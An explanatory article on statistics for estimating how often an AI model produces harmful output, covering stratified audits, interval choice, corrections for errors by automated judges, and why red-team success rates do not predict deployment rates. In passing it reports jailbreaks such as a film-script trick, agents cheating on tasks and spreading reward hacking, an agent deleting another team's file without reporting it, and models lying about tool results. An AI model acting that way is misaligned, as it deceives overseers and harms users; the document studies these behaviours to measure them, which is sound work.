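In their simulations, with violations at 0.5% of items and 10,000 labels, using the score made the interval about 46% narrower. Squaring the score, which favours high-scoring items more strongly, narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Such an extreme weighting gives low-scoring items a tiny chance of selection, so any low-scoring violation that is selected gets a huge weight. Putting 9,500 of 10,000 labels near the threshold is the same mistake.

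Dobi and colleagues also simulated a classifier that gets worse over time. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration. A worse classifier therefore only makes a random audit's estimate less precise. This is a major advantage over the selection odds ratio, which gives a biased answer when the flags change.

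Pinterest also uses the same daily sample to estimate prevalence by country, by the age of the content and by the part of the site where people saw it. A developer with a large enough audit could estimate prevalence by product or language.

### Learning where to sample

The optimal split depends on how common harm is in each stratum, which is what the developer is trying to find out. The developer can start with a small pilot sample and adjust the split as labels arrive. *“You” Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes Threadsafe, a system that takes this approach to check language models that label online comments as toxic. It spends a tenth of the budget on a pilot, then buys human labels in four waves. Before each wave, a statistical model predicts which comments are toxic, and the system samples more heavily where those predictions are uncertain and where a comment matters most to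 the result.

The predictions may be wrong, so Threadsafe draws at least a tenth of each wave uniformly at random. This limits how much misleading predictions can inflate the error. Because the system records every selection probability, its estimates of totals and trends are unbiased whatever the model predicts. Yue and Vance prove that this holds even if the labelling model's scores are set with full knowledge of the human labels and designed to mislead the audit.

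*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) compares ways to choose which of a language model's labels humans should check. For the same precision, a rule learned from earlier checks needed 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform sampling. Simpler rules may not improve on uniform sampling. Checking the labels that the model was least sure about did about as well, and checking those on which models disagreed did much worse.

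### Intervals when few harmful conversations turn up

An estimate based on four cases needs a carefully chosen interval. The usual method, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimate. For the developer's simple random audit, it gives a range of 1,100 to 8,900 harmful conversations, while the exact calculation gives 2,100 to 11,200. If the developer repeated the audit many times, the Wald interval would contain the true number in about 91% of audits rather than the intended 95%, and the exact interval would contain it in about 96%. Almost all the Wald interval's failures would occur when reviewers found one harmful conversation or none, so the developer would conclude that harm was rarer than it is.

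*CleanScore* (2026) reports a similar calculation for audits of AI benchmarks. In a population of 1,000 items with sparse outcomes, Wald intervals contained the true value 91.3% of the time when the audit covered 50 items and 94.7% of the time when it covered 200. The paper recommends relying on a more cautious interval, which makes no assumption about how the outcomes are distributed, when an audit covers fewer than 200 items or fewer than 30 of them have a non-zero result.

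By that rule, the developer's four cases are far too few for a Wald interval. But an interval that avoids the Wald interval's assumptions can be useless for rare harms. Choi and colleagues give one based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 10,000 labels, its margin is about 1.4 percentage points, or 136,000 conversations, because the margin doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. The exact interval is a better choice for a simple random sample.

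Coverage can be much worse in very small samples. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulated testing 10 people from a population of 100 in which 10 were ill. Although the test was fairly accurate, Wald intervals contained the true prevalence only 76.7% of the time. An adjusted Bayesian interval, which starts from a weak prior belief about the positive rate, contained it 97.6% of the time.

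Stratification makes this problem worse. Under the optimal split, reviewers can expect to find only 0.8 harmful conversations among the 8,000 low-score ones, and they find none in about 44% of audits. A Wald interval is then calculated as if the low-score stratum contained no harm. Over many audits, it would contain the true total only about 79% of the time. So the design with the smallest standard error in the table would often make the developer's estimate look more precise than it is. The interval needs an upper limit for the low-score stratum that allows for harmful conversations even when reviewers find none. The discussion of very rare harms covers how to set this limit.

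Yue and Vance measured coverage in simulated audits of comments that already had human labels. With 250 labels, 95% intervals from uniform sampling contained the true value 90% of the time on average, but only 59% in the worst case. Coverage was 93% on average and 69% in the worst case for a stratified design, and 95% and 92% for Threadsafe. These results are for trends, such as how toxicity changes with the depth of a reply, which can depend heavily on a small number of comments. Threadsafe's intervals were also reliable for prevalence, but at least 7.5% of the comments in every dataset were toxic or otherwise abusive. Since 7.5% is 150 times the rate in the running example, the result may not hold for rare harms.

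They also tried the common shortcut of calibrating the model's scores on a random sample and then applying the calibrated scores to every comment. When they estimated trends this way, the intervals contained the true value in 21% of audits with 250 labels and 5% of audits with 8,000. Calibration did not remove the pattern of errors that distorted the trends, so adding labels narrowed the intervals without correcting the estimates.

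When harm is rare, the developer can also pool its audits, as Pinterest does when it combines daily samples into weekly figures. In six monthly audits of 10,000 unflagged conversations each, the developer would find about 24 harmful ones in total. If conditions stayed as in the example, the exact interval would narrow from 0.02–0.11% to about 0.04–0.07%. But the result would be an average over half a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model in that time.

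## Errors made by human reviewers and automated judges

The estimates so far assume that every label is correct, but human reviewers and automated judges both mislabel some conversations. Developers use language models as judges because the models can label millions of conversations cheaply. Two rates describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it labels harmless.

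Suppose the developer runs a model judge on all 9,980,000 unflagged conversations, of which 4,000 (0.04%) are harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It correctly labels 3,200 of the harmful conversations, but it also mislabels 0.1% of the 9,976,000 harmless ones, or 9,976. In total it labels about 13,200 conversations harmful, or 0.13%, which is more than three times the true rate. About three-quarters of these are false positives.

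### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for test errors in 1978. If p is the true prevalence, then

apparent rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the true positives and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00132 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.04%. The answer is right, but only because the developer used the exact specificity. Slightly different beliefs about it lead to very different estimates from the same 13,200 positives:

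| Believed specificity | Estimated prevalence | Estimated harmful conversations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.17% | 16,500 |
| 99.95% | 0.10% | 10,200 |
| 99.9% (true) | 0.04% | 4,000 |
| 99.87% | 0.003% | 250 |
| 99.8% | below zero | none |

The correction subtracts the expected false alarms, about 0.10%, from an apparent rate of 0.13%. The remainder is small, so a small mistake in the amount subtracted changes it a lot. A mistake in the judge's assumed sensitivity changes the estimate less. The developer would estimate 5,300 harmful conversations if it believed the judge caught 60% of them, and 3,400 if it believed the judge caught 95%.

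Ordinary validation sets are too small to measure specificity this precisely. If the developer tests the judge on 1,000 conversations known to be harmless, it can expect one false alarm on average. It has a 37% chance of seeing none, in which case it will conclude that specificity is 100% and estimate 16,500 harmful conversations. It has a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which will make its estimate negative.

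Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. This is sensible for one estimate but biases an average of many upward, because it only corrects estimates that are too low. In simulations by Ge and colleagues, with samples of 10 people and a fairly inaccurate test, the estimates averaged 13.7% when the true prevalence was 10%. A developer that averages monthly estimates should keep the negative ones until it has calculated the average.

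The same judge would instead undercount harmful conversations in the flagged log. Among the 20,000 flagged conversations, it would catch 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raise only 19 false alarms. Its positives would be correct 98% of the time there, compared with 24% among unflagged conversations. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates AI tools for detecting fabricated citations, gives a real example of positives being less reliable when the target is rare. If 2% of citations are fabricated, only about 16% of warnings from even the best tools are correct.

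Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest, where a language model labels the content. When violations are rare, false alarms matter more than misses, so labelling errors raise measured prevalence. They add that most false alarms are items close to what the policy forbids, so a rise in the uncorrected figure may still reflect a real decline in quality.

When a log has both biased selection and labelling errors, an analyst has to correct the labelling errors first. This is because, in the model by Böttcher and colleagues, selection determines who gets tested, and test errors then distort the results. For the flagged log, correcting the judge's errors turns 4.1% back into a positivity of 5%, and correcting for selection then turns 5% into 0.05%.

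A developer may only need to know whether harm is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to convert that limit into an apparent rate, instead of converting the apparent rate into a prevalence. With this judge, a limit of 0.1% for unflagged conversations becomes an apparent rate of 0.18%. The observed rate of 0.13% is below that, but the developer still has to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

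### Silent judges and mismatched units

No formula can correct the results of a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. For that batch, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever error rates the analyst uses.

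The paper also warns against mixing units. Its judge caught about a fifth of defect patterns, but the correction needs the share of defective turns that the judge caught. If the judge flags 10% of turns as defective, using the mismatched figure gives a true rate of 29% to 56%, which the paper treats only as a rough illustration.

The same mistake would lead the developer to underestimate false alarms about tenfold. Suppose the judge's specificity is 99.9% for a single reply, a conversation has ten replies, and one alarm is enough to label the whole conversation harmful. If the errors are independent, specificity for a conversation is only about 99%, and the judge would raise about 100,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

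### The Santa Clara antibody study

The best-known dispute over specificity during the pandemic concerned *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 3,330 county residents in early April 2020 and tested their blood for antibodies. Fifty of the tests (1.5%) were positive.

The sample was 63% women and 8% Hispanic, while the county was half women and 26% Hispanic. Reweighting by sex, ethnicity and postcode raised the estimate to 2.8%. After correcting for test errors under three sets of assumptions, Bendavid and colleagues estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases. That many infections would mean the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from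 other outbreaks.

The evidence on specificity came from 401 blood samples known to be negative, mostly from the test's manufacturer. The test was right on 399 of them, or 99.5%, with a 95% interval of 98.3% to 99.9%. At a specificity of 98.5%, which is inside that interval, 3,330 people with no antibodies would produce about 50 false positives. Bendavid and colleagues warned that if specificity was below 97.9%, their estimate would fall below 1% and its interval would include zero.

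Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the counts without the demographic weights. If specificity is exactly 99.5% and sensitivity is 80%, the estimated prevalence is 1.3%. Gelman and Carpenter instead treated both rates as unknown and estimated them together with the prevalence, using the validation results as data. The 95% interval for prevalence was 0% to 1.8%, so nearly all the survey's positives could have been false.

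A revised version of the study added validation data, bringing the total to 13 studies of specificity and 3 of sensitivity. It pooled them as if the test performed equally well in each, although their results differed too much for that. When Gelman and Carpenter let the error rates vary between studies, the interval for the infection rate widened to between 0% and 16%. The upper end is high because three sensitivity studies are too few to rule out that the test missed most infections. Gelman and Carpenter considered such a low sensitivity implausible, and when they assumed that the error rates vary only moderately, the interval narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

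That last interval depends partly on their judgement, as they acknowledge, but treating the error rates as identical everywhere is also an assumption, and a less believable one. The reanalysis shows that the data were too weak to support the original estimate, not that the estimate was too high.

The developer has a harder problem than Bendavid and colleagues had, because the prevalence of harmful outputs is about one-thirtieth of their 1.3%. A validation set of 401 would be almost useless.

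### Verification bias

To measure the accuracy of a judge or classifier, the developer needs trusted labels, which come from reviewers careful enough that it can treat their labels as correct. It usually has many of these for flagged conversations and few for the rest, which makes the flags look better at catching harm than they are.

In the example, reviewers have confirmed 1,000 harmful conversations, all of them flagged. The flags' sensitivity therefore appears to be 100%, although they miss four out of five harmful conversations. Reading 10,000 random unflagged conversations hardly helps if the developer simply adds the results together. Reviewers would find four more harmful conversations, and the apparent sensitivity would be 1,000/1,004, or 99.6%. Apparent specificity would be only 34%, because 19,000 of the 28,996 harmless conversations with labels were flagged.

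Begg and Greenes published the usual correction in 1983. The analyst estimates the share of true cases separately among flagged and unflagged items, scales each estimate up to its whole group, and then calculates sensitivity and specificity. In the example, this gives a sensitivity of 20%, matching the recall calculated earlier, and a specificity of 99.8%.

The simple correction assumes that unflagged conversations with trusted labels are typical of all unflagged conversations. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats partial verification as a missing-data problem and distinguishes cases where recorded information explains who got the trusted test from cases where it doesn't. The simple correction fails if reviewers picked unflagged conversations because they looked odd and nobody recorded what looked odd about them. Drawing the conversations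 at random avoids this problem.

Trusted labels for flagged items are still useful for removing false alarms. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of add-on "skills" for AI coding assistants that are safe separately but could allow something dangerous together, such as reading private files and sending them over the internet. An automatic scanner flagged 22% of 211,575 pairs. A pair could match several of ten risky patterns, so the researchers sampled 20 matches for each pattern, and a person checked all 200 with help from two language models.

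Only 18% of matches were real risks after weighting by how common each pattern was, with a 95% interval of 11% to 27%. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky, less than a fifth of the flagged rate. The 4% figure depends on an assumption about how matches overlap within a pair. Without that assumption, their estimate implies only that at most 6.8% of pairs are risky.

The audit covered only flagged matches, so it can't show how many risky pairs the scanner missed. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) also checked flagged items. They searched 777,000 English chatbot conversations for users mistreating the model. Their list of hostile phrases and an OpenAI moderation classifier together flagged 3.0% of users' messages. After labelling samples of the flagged messages, mostly with a language model, they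 lowered their estimate of mistreatment to 0.9% of messages.

Precision varied widely between categories. Of the matches for attempts to coerce the model into ignoring its rules, 82% were correct, compared with 1% of the matches for hate speech. Zeng and colleagues also checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found 4 missed cases under a broader definition of mistreatment. If those 29 were typical, the detectors missed far more cases than they caught, and the rate under the broader definition would be above 10%. Twenty-nine messages are too few for a good estimate, but they show that the 0.9% estimate is corrected only for false alarms.

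### Error rates from hard cases and from other models

A developer might measure its judge's error rates on difficult conversations, where mistakes are easiest to find, and then use those rates to correct results for ordinary traffic. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows why this is risky. Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and varied how strongly the prompts pushed them to answer. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim. Crayton then audited the scorer on 550 responses chosen to include many difficult ones, and on 288 balanced across models and prompts. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may also be wrong.

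For a neutral follow-up prompt, the scorer's precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) was 67% in the difficult sample and 96% in the balanced one. For a prompt that appealed to authority, it was 63% and 97%. The intervals are wide, and precision would change with the share of actual positives in the sample even if the scorer's error rates stayed the same. But the error rates also differed, since Crayton's counts give a sensitivity of 66% in the difficult sample and 97% in the balanced one, and a specificity of 86% and 89%.

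These differences are large enough for a correction to make the estimate worse. In the balanced sample, the scorer labelled 48% of responses positive, and the reference rate was 43%. Correcting the 48% with the Rogan-Gladen formula and the error rates from the difficult sample would give 66%, which is much further from the reference rate.

The developer could underestimate or overestimate harm, depending on which conversations it uses to measure the judge's specificity. Harmless conversations in the flagged log are often about poisons or weapons, so the judge's specificity on them might be only 99%. The formula would then subtract 1 percentage point from an apparent rate of 0.13%, giving a negative estimate. A test set of recipes and spreadsheet questions might instead suggest a specificity of 100%, which gives an estimate of 16,500 harmful conversations. The judge's sensitivity is likely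 to be lower on unflagged traffic than on flagged cases, because harm that the classifiers missed is probably harder for the judge to recognise too.

A judge's error rates can also change when the developer releases a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined judges grading two models' answers to exam questions. Youden's J, a common measure of a judge's quality, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

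Dividing by J magnifies any mistake in the numerator, so a poor judge is especially risky. But even a good judge can make a comparison between models unfair when harm is rare. Suppose the developer's new model is as harmful as the old one, but its writing style raises the judge's false alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.13%. If the developer kept using the old error rates, the estimate for unflagged conversations would rise from 4,000 to about 7,700. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before reusing the judge's error rates, but J would fall by only 0.0003 here, so the developer should check the false alarm rate directly.

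### Rogan-Gladen and prediction-powered inference

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction for model judges, with an interval that allows for uncertainty in the apparent rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. In their simulations, where the judge had error rates of 10% and 30%, intervals based on its raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time.

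Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is an alternative that doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. The analyst measures the judge's average error in a random sample with trusted labels and subtracts it from the judge's apparent rate. In 10,000 unflagged conversations, the judge would label about 13 as harmful and careful reviewers would label 4, so the judge's rate is too high by 9 in 10,000, or 0.09 percentage points. Subtracting that from the apparent rate of 0.13% gives 0.04%.

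Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the trusted labels are a random subset of the data. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the reviewers' rate and weights the judge's labels according to how informative they are. In the example, the best weight is about 0.24.

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works if the share of harmful cases differs between the trusted labels and the conversations the developer wants to measure. PPI can fail badly in that situation. If half the conversations in the developer's test set were harmful, the judge's misses would outnumber its false alarms, and PPI would estimate prevalence at about 10%.

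These positions are compatible because they concern different data. If the developer can label a random sample of current traffic, it has no reason to use Rogan-Gladen, which is less precise. If it can only label other conversations, for example because customers' conversations are private, Rogan-Gladen is the better choice. The developer must then assume that the judge's error rates are the same in those conversations as in current traffic, and Crayton's audits show how unsafe that assumption can be.

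Lee and colleagues also ask whether a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the trusted labels alone. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested would have improved on the human labels, though one would have on an easier benchmark. A judge has to be much more accurate to help when harms are rare. By their formula, a judge with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.98% to be worth using in the example.

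Here is how precise each method would be with 10,000 trusted labels, if the judge has read every unflagged conversation:

| Method | Standard error (harmful conversations) |
|---|---:|
| Rogan-Gladen | 4,070 |
| PPI | 3,280 |
| Trusted labels alone | 2,000 |
| PPI++ | 1,790 |
| Trusted labels stratified by the judge's verdict | 950 |

Every method except the one in the last row uses a simple random sample. Rogan-Gladen and plain PPI do worse than ignoring the judge because its many false alarms add noise to their estimates. The method in the last row uses the judge only to sort conversations into strata, as two-phase sampling does with the flags.

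### Buying trusted labels

The developer should use this stratified design if it can label current traffic. Its judge has divided the unflagged conversations into 13,200 positives, 24% of which are harmful, and about 9,967,000 negatives, 0.008% of which are harmful. The developer doesn't know these percentages in advance. It can estimate the rate among the positives from a few hundred labels. A small pilot would probably find no harmful conversations among the negatives, so the developer has to guess that rate, preferably on the high side.

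1. **Set the number of labels.** Multiplying each stratum's size by its standard deviation, as in Neyman allocation, gives about 5,700 for the positives and 89,300 for the negatives. Add the two, divide by the standard error wanted, and square the result. For a standard error of 800 harmful conversations, the answer is about 14,000 labels. Reaching the same precision without a judge would take about 62,000.

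2. **Divide them between the strata.** Neyman allocation puts about 94% of the labels among the judge's negatives. Using 1,000 labels for the positives and 13,000 for the negatives is close enough.

3. **Check the trusted labels.** Crayton recommends hiding the automatic labels from the raters and having two of them label some of the same responses independently. The developer should also have a second reviewer read every conversation among the judge's negatives that the first reviewer called harmful. Each of these represents 767 conversations, so if reviewers wrongly condemned just one harmless conversation in 10,000, they would add about 1,000 to the estimate. Rereading positives doesn't recover harm that reviewers missed, so the developer should have a second reviewer read some of the conversations they cleared as well.

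4. **Scale up each stratum.** Suppose reviewers find 243 harmful conversations among the 1,000 positives and 1 among the 13,000 negatives. These represent about 3,200 and 770. Adding the 1,000 from the flagged log gives about 4,970, or 0.05% of all conversations.

5. **Carry the uncertainty through.** For each stratum, draw many plausible values for the share of harmful conversations, given what reviewers found, and recalculate the total each time. The middle 95% of the totals is the interval. Here it runs from about 4,200 to 7,800, compared with 2,800 to 9,800 for a simple random sample of the same size in which reviewers find six.

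The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, is a common way to make the draws in step 5. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a version of it to correct for the errors of a classifier that compares reviewers' comments on scientific papers. The classifier was right on 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. In each of 10,000 rounds, the procedure resamples the papers, draws new values of sensitivity and specificity around the observed ones, and applies the Rogan-Gladen formula.

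That works when the validation data contain some errors of each type. But if a classifier had made no mistakes on the 94 pairs, every round would set its specificity to exactly 100%. Crayton avoids this by drawing from beta distributions, which allow for errors that haven't appeared yet. With only 48 reference labels per prompt, the resulting interval for the difference between two prompts ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful but reflects how little the labels could establish.

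The developer would face the same problem in about 35% of audits, because reviewers would find no harmful conversations among the 13,000 negatives. Every bootstrap sample would then also contain none, and the interval would be about 3,850 to 4,550, which excludes the true total of 5,000. Draws from a beta distribution would raise the upper limit to about 6,200.

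## Whether red-team results predict rates in ordinary use

All the estimates so far use conversations that real people had with the model, so a developer can make them only after release. Before release, the developer has a red-team log and might try to correct the attack success rate the way it would correct positivity.

### Why more attempts don't help

The deployment rate depends both on what people ask and on how the model responds. Divide conversations into kinds. For each kind, let w be its share of all conversations, and let f be the share of those conversations in which the model produces something harmful. Then

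deployment rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

with one term for each kind. A red-team log contains evidence about f, but only for the kinds of conversation that testers chose to imitate. It contains no evidence about w, because the testers decide how often to try each kind.

In the running example, suppose some users have learned that the model will give dangerous instructions if they ask for them as dialogue in a film script:

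| Kind | Conversations | Failure rate (f) | Harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film-script trick | 3,000 | 40% | 1,200 |
| Everything else | 9,997,000 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 0.05% | 5,000 |

Before release, testers tried the trick 1,000 times and succeeded 400 times. Their attack success rate of 40% is a good estimate of f for the trick, but it is 800 times the deployment rate of 0.05%. Making 10,000 attempts would narrow the 95% interval from 37–43% to 39–41% but would not bring the estimate closer to the deployment rate.

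The two rates don't have to move together either:

| Change | Attack success rate | Harmful conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40% | 5,000 |
| The trick spreads online and ten times as many people use it | 40% | 15,800 |
| The model gets twice as bad at everything else | 40% | 8,800 |
| The developer trains the model to refuse nine-tenths of the requests that used to work | 4% | 3,920 |

After the fix, the developer could truthfully announce that its attack success rate had fallen by 90%, while harmful conversations had fallen by 22%.

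The corrections for preferential testing can't turn red-team results into an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Inverse-probability weighting requires every ordinary conversation to have some chance of selection, and a conversation about soup recipes has no chance of appearing in a red-team log. Many of the testers' prompts would also never occur in ordinary use, so no weight could make them representative of it.

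The developer could estimate part of the total by searching its logs for the trick. If it found 3,000 uses, it could multiply by 40% and estimate 1,200 harmful conversations. That would leave out the other 3,800, and it assumes ordinary users are as good at the trick as professional testers. If users wrote clumsier versions that worked 15% of the time, the right number would be 450.

### When attack success rates are comparable

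Attack success rates can be hard to compare even with each other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when these rates can show that one model is safer than another, or that one attack works better than another. They start from a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, how likely each harmful goal is to come up, and what the attacker can do. An attack success rate then estimates the probability of success under that threat model. Comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (which they call conceptual coherence) and if the experiments measure those probabilities accurately (measurement validity).

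Published attack success rates often can't be meaningfully compared, because they usually measure the share of goals that attackers achieved, and studies allow different numbers of attempts per goal. One study reported 89% for an attack that varies the settings a model uses to generate text, and 31% for a well-known attack that adds a string of odd characters to the prompt. The well-known attack was given one response per prompt, while the new one was given 392, eight at each of 49 settings, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

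Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that study on two Llama 2 models, generating 49 responses to each of 100 prompts at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed around 20%, except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. This can happen because randomness spreads the risk over more prompts. If one prompt works 40% of the time and another never works, the average is 20%, and repeated tries will succeed on only one. If both work 20% of the time, the average is still 20%, but 49 tries will almost certainly succeed on both.

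Researchers also sent plain harmful prompts to one Llama 2 model up to 50 times each at a highly random setting, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks (prompts or settings designed to get around a model's safeguards) in an earlier study had scored 88%, although with a different judge. A high score can therefore come mostly from repeated attempts.

Measurement validity can fail because of the prompts or the judge. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found only one where complying would clearly violate it. They also show that a judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two equally vulnerable models can produce attack success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other if it makes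 different kinds of mistakes on each.

Even a comparison that meets both conditions applies only to the goals in its threat model. An attack success rate would equal the deployment rate if testers randomly sampled prompts from ordinary use and tried each one once, but that would not be red-teaming.

### A rate for 25 scenarios

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are easy to misread because they are averages over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still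 using, then finished without reporting it.

The tracker sets w to 1/25 for every scenario in the formula above. A model could score 8% by cheating in 8% of runs in every scenario, or by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. A company that used a model with the second pattern only for tasks like those two would see it cheat constantly, while most other companies would see no cheating. Because Gray Swan gives every model the same scenarios, the scores are good evidence about which models cheat more in those scenarios, but they aren't estimates of how often any model cheats in ordinary use.

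Small changes to a scenario can also change f a lot. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with three versions of the instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when the instructions didn't mention cheating. They cheated in 8.5% when the instructions included a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, although the warnings made four of the models cheat more.

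How often an agent cheats can also depend on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. To estimate a deployment rate from either number, a company would need to know how often its agents see each other cheat.

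Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming contests. In one that ended in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times. The success rate could reasonably be given as 2.8% of messages or as the 26% of participants who succeeded at least once. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each in twelve days, and the contest series has paid out over $1 million in prizes, so we can't infer much about ordinary users from either rate.

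### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested directly whether a developer can forecast deployment rates before release. Their deployment simulation works as follows:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep everything up to and including each message, which they call the prefix, and discard what came after.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
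3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a grader model label each reply for every tracked category. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

This supplies both parts of the formula. The old conversations provide w, because a random sample contains each kind of request about as often as users make it, and the new model's replies provide f. The forecast will be wrong if people use the new model differently from the old one, or if the new model behaves differently in the simulation than in real use.

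In the running example, replaying 100,000 conversations with an equally harmful new model would produce about 50 harmful replies, giving a 95% interval of roughly 37 to 66 per 100,000 for the rate. A judge with 99.9% specificity would add about 100 false alarms, so reviewers would still have to check the replies it flags.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of ChatGPT's reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven were disallowed or unsafe content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nearly all the rest were forms of dishonesty or unhelpfulness, such as inventing a tool's results.

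They compared the forecasts with two alternatives. The previous-rate baseline assumes the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The other baseline uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which cover nine of the content categories. These prompts came from real users and led earlier models to misbehave. They are closer to ordinary use than most red-team attacks, so they give adversarial testing a fairly good chance of doing well in the comparison.

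The failure rate on these prompts is only loosely related to the rate in deployment. GPT-5 failed on 11.7% of the hate prompts and GPT-5.2 on 2.1%, but GPT-5.2 produced hateful content more often in ordinary use, in 17.8 replies per 100,000 compared with 11.4 for GPT-5.

To convert failure rates on these prompts into forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

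log(deployment rate) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

If α is 1, halving the failure rate on the prompts halves the forecast, and if α is 0, it has no effect on the forecast. Each line was fitted to only three data points, one for each earlier model, so the fit was bound to be rough. For hate, the published figures imply an α between 0.1 and 0.2, so halving the failure rate on the prompts would lower the forecast by only about a tenth.

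### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was best at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. Among the content categories whose deployment rate changed by at least 1.5 times between versions, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts. (For this test, Williams and colleagues compared two models' failure rates on the prompts directly, without the fitted line.) Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of this size.

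The gap between 92% and 54% comes from few cases. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of the 13 larger changes, and the Challenging Prompts did for 7. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test could not predict any change. This is a weakness of the baseline, but without extremism the scores are 9 out of 10 and 7 out of 10, which is weak evidence that the simulation predicts better. Including the smaller changes, the simulation got 20 of 27 directions right and the Challenging Prompts got 16.

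For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared forecasts of the rates themselves. Here are seven of the 20 categories, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Category | Simulation | Previous rate | Fitted from Challenging Prompts | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
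| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | n/a | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | n/a | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | n/a | 35.2 |

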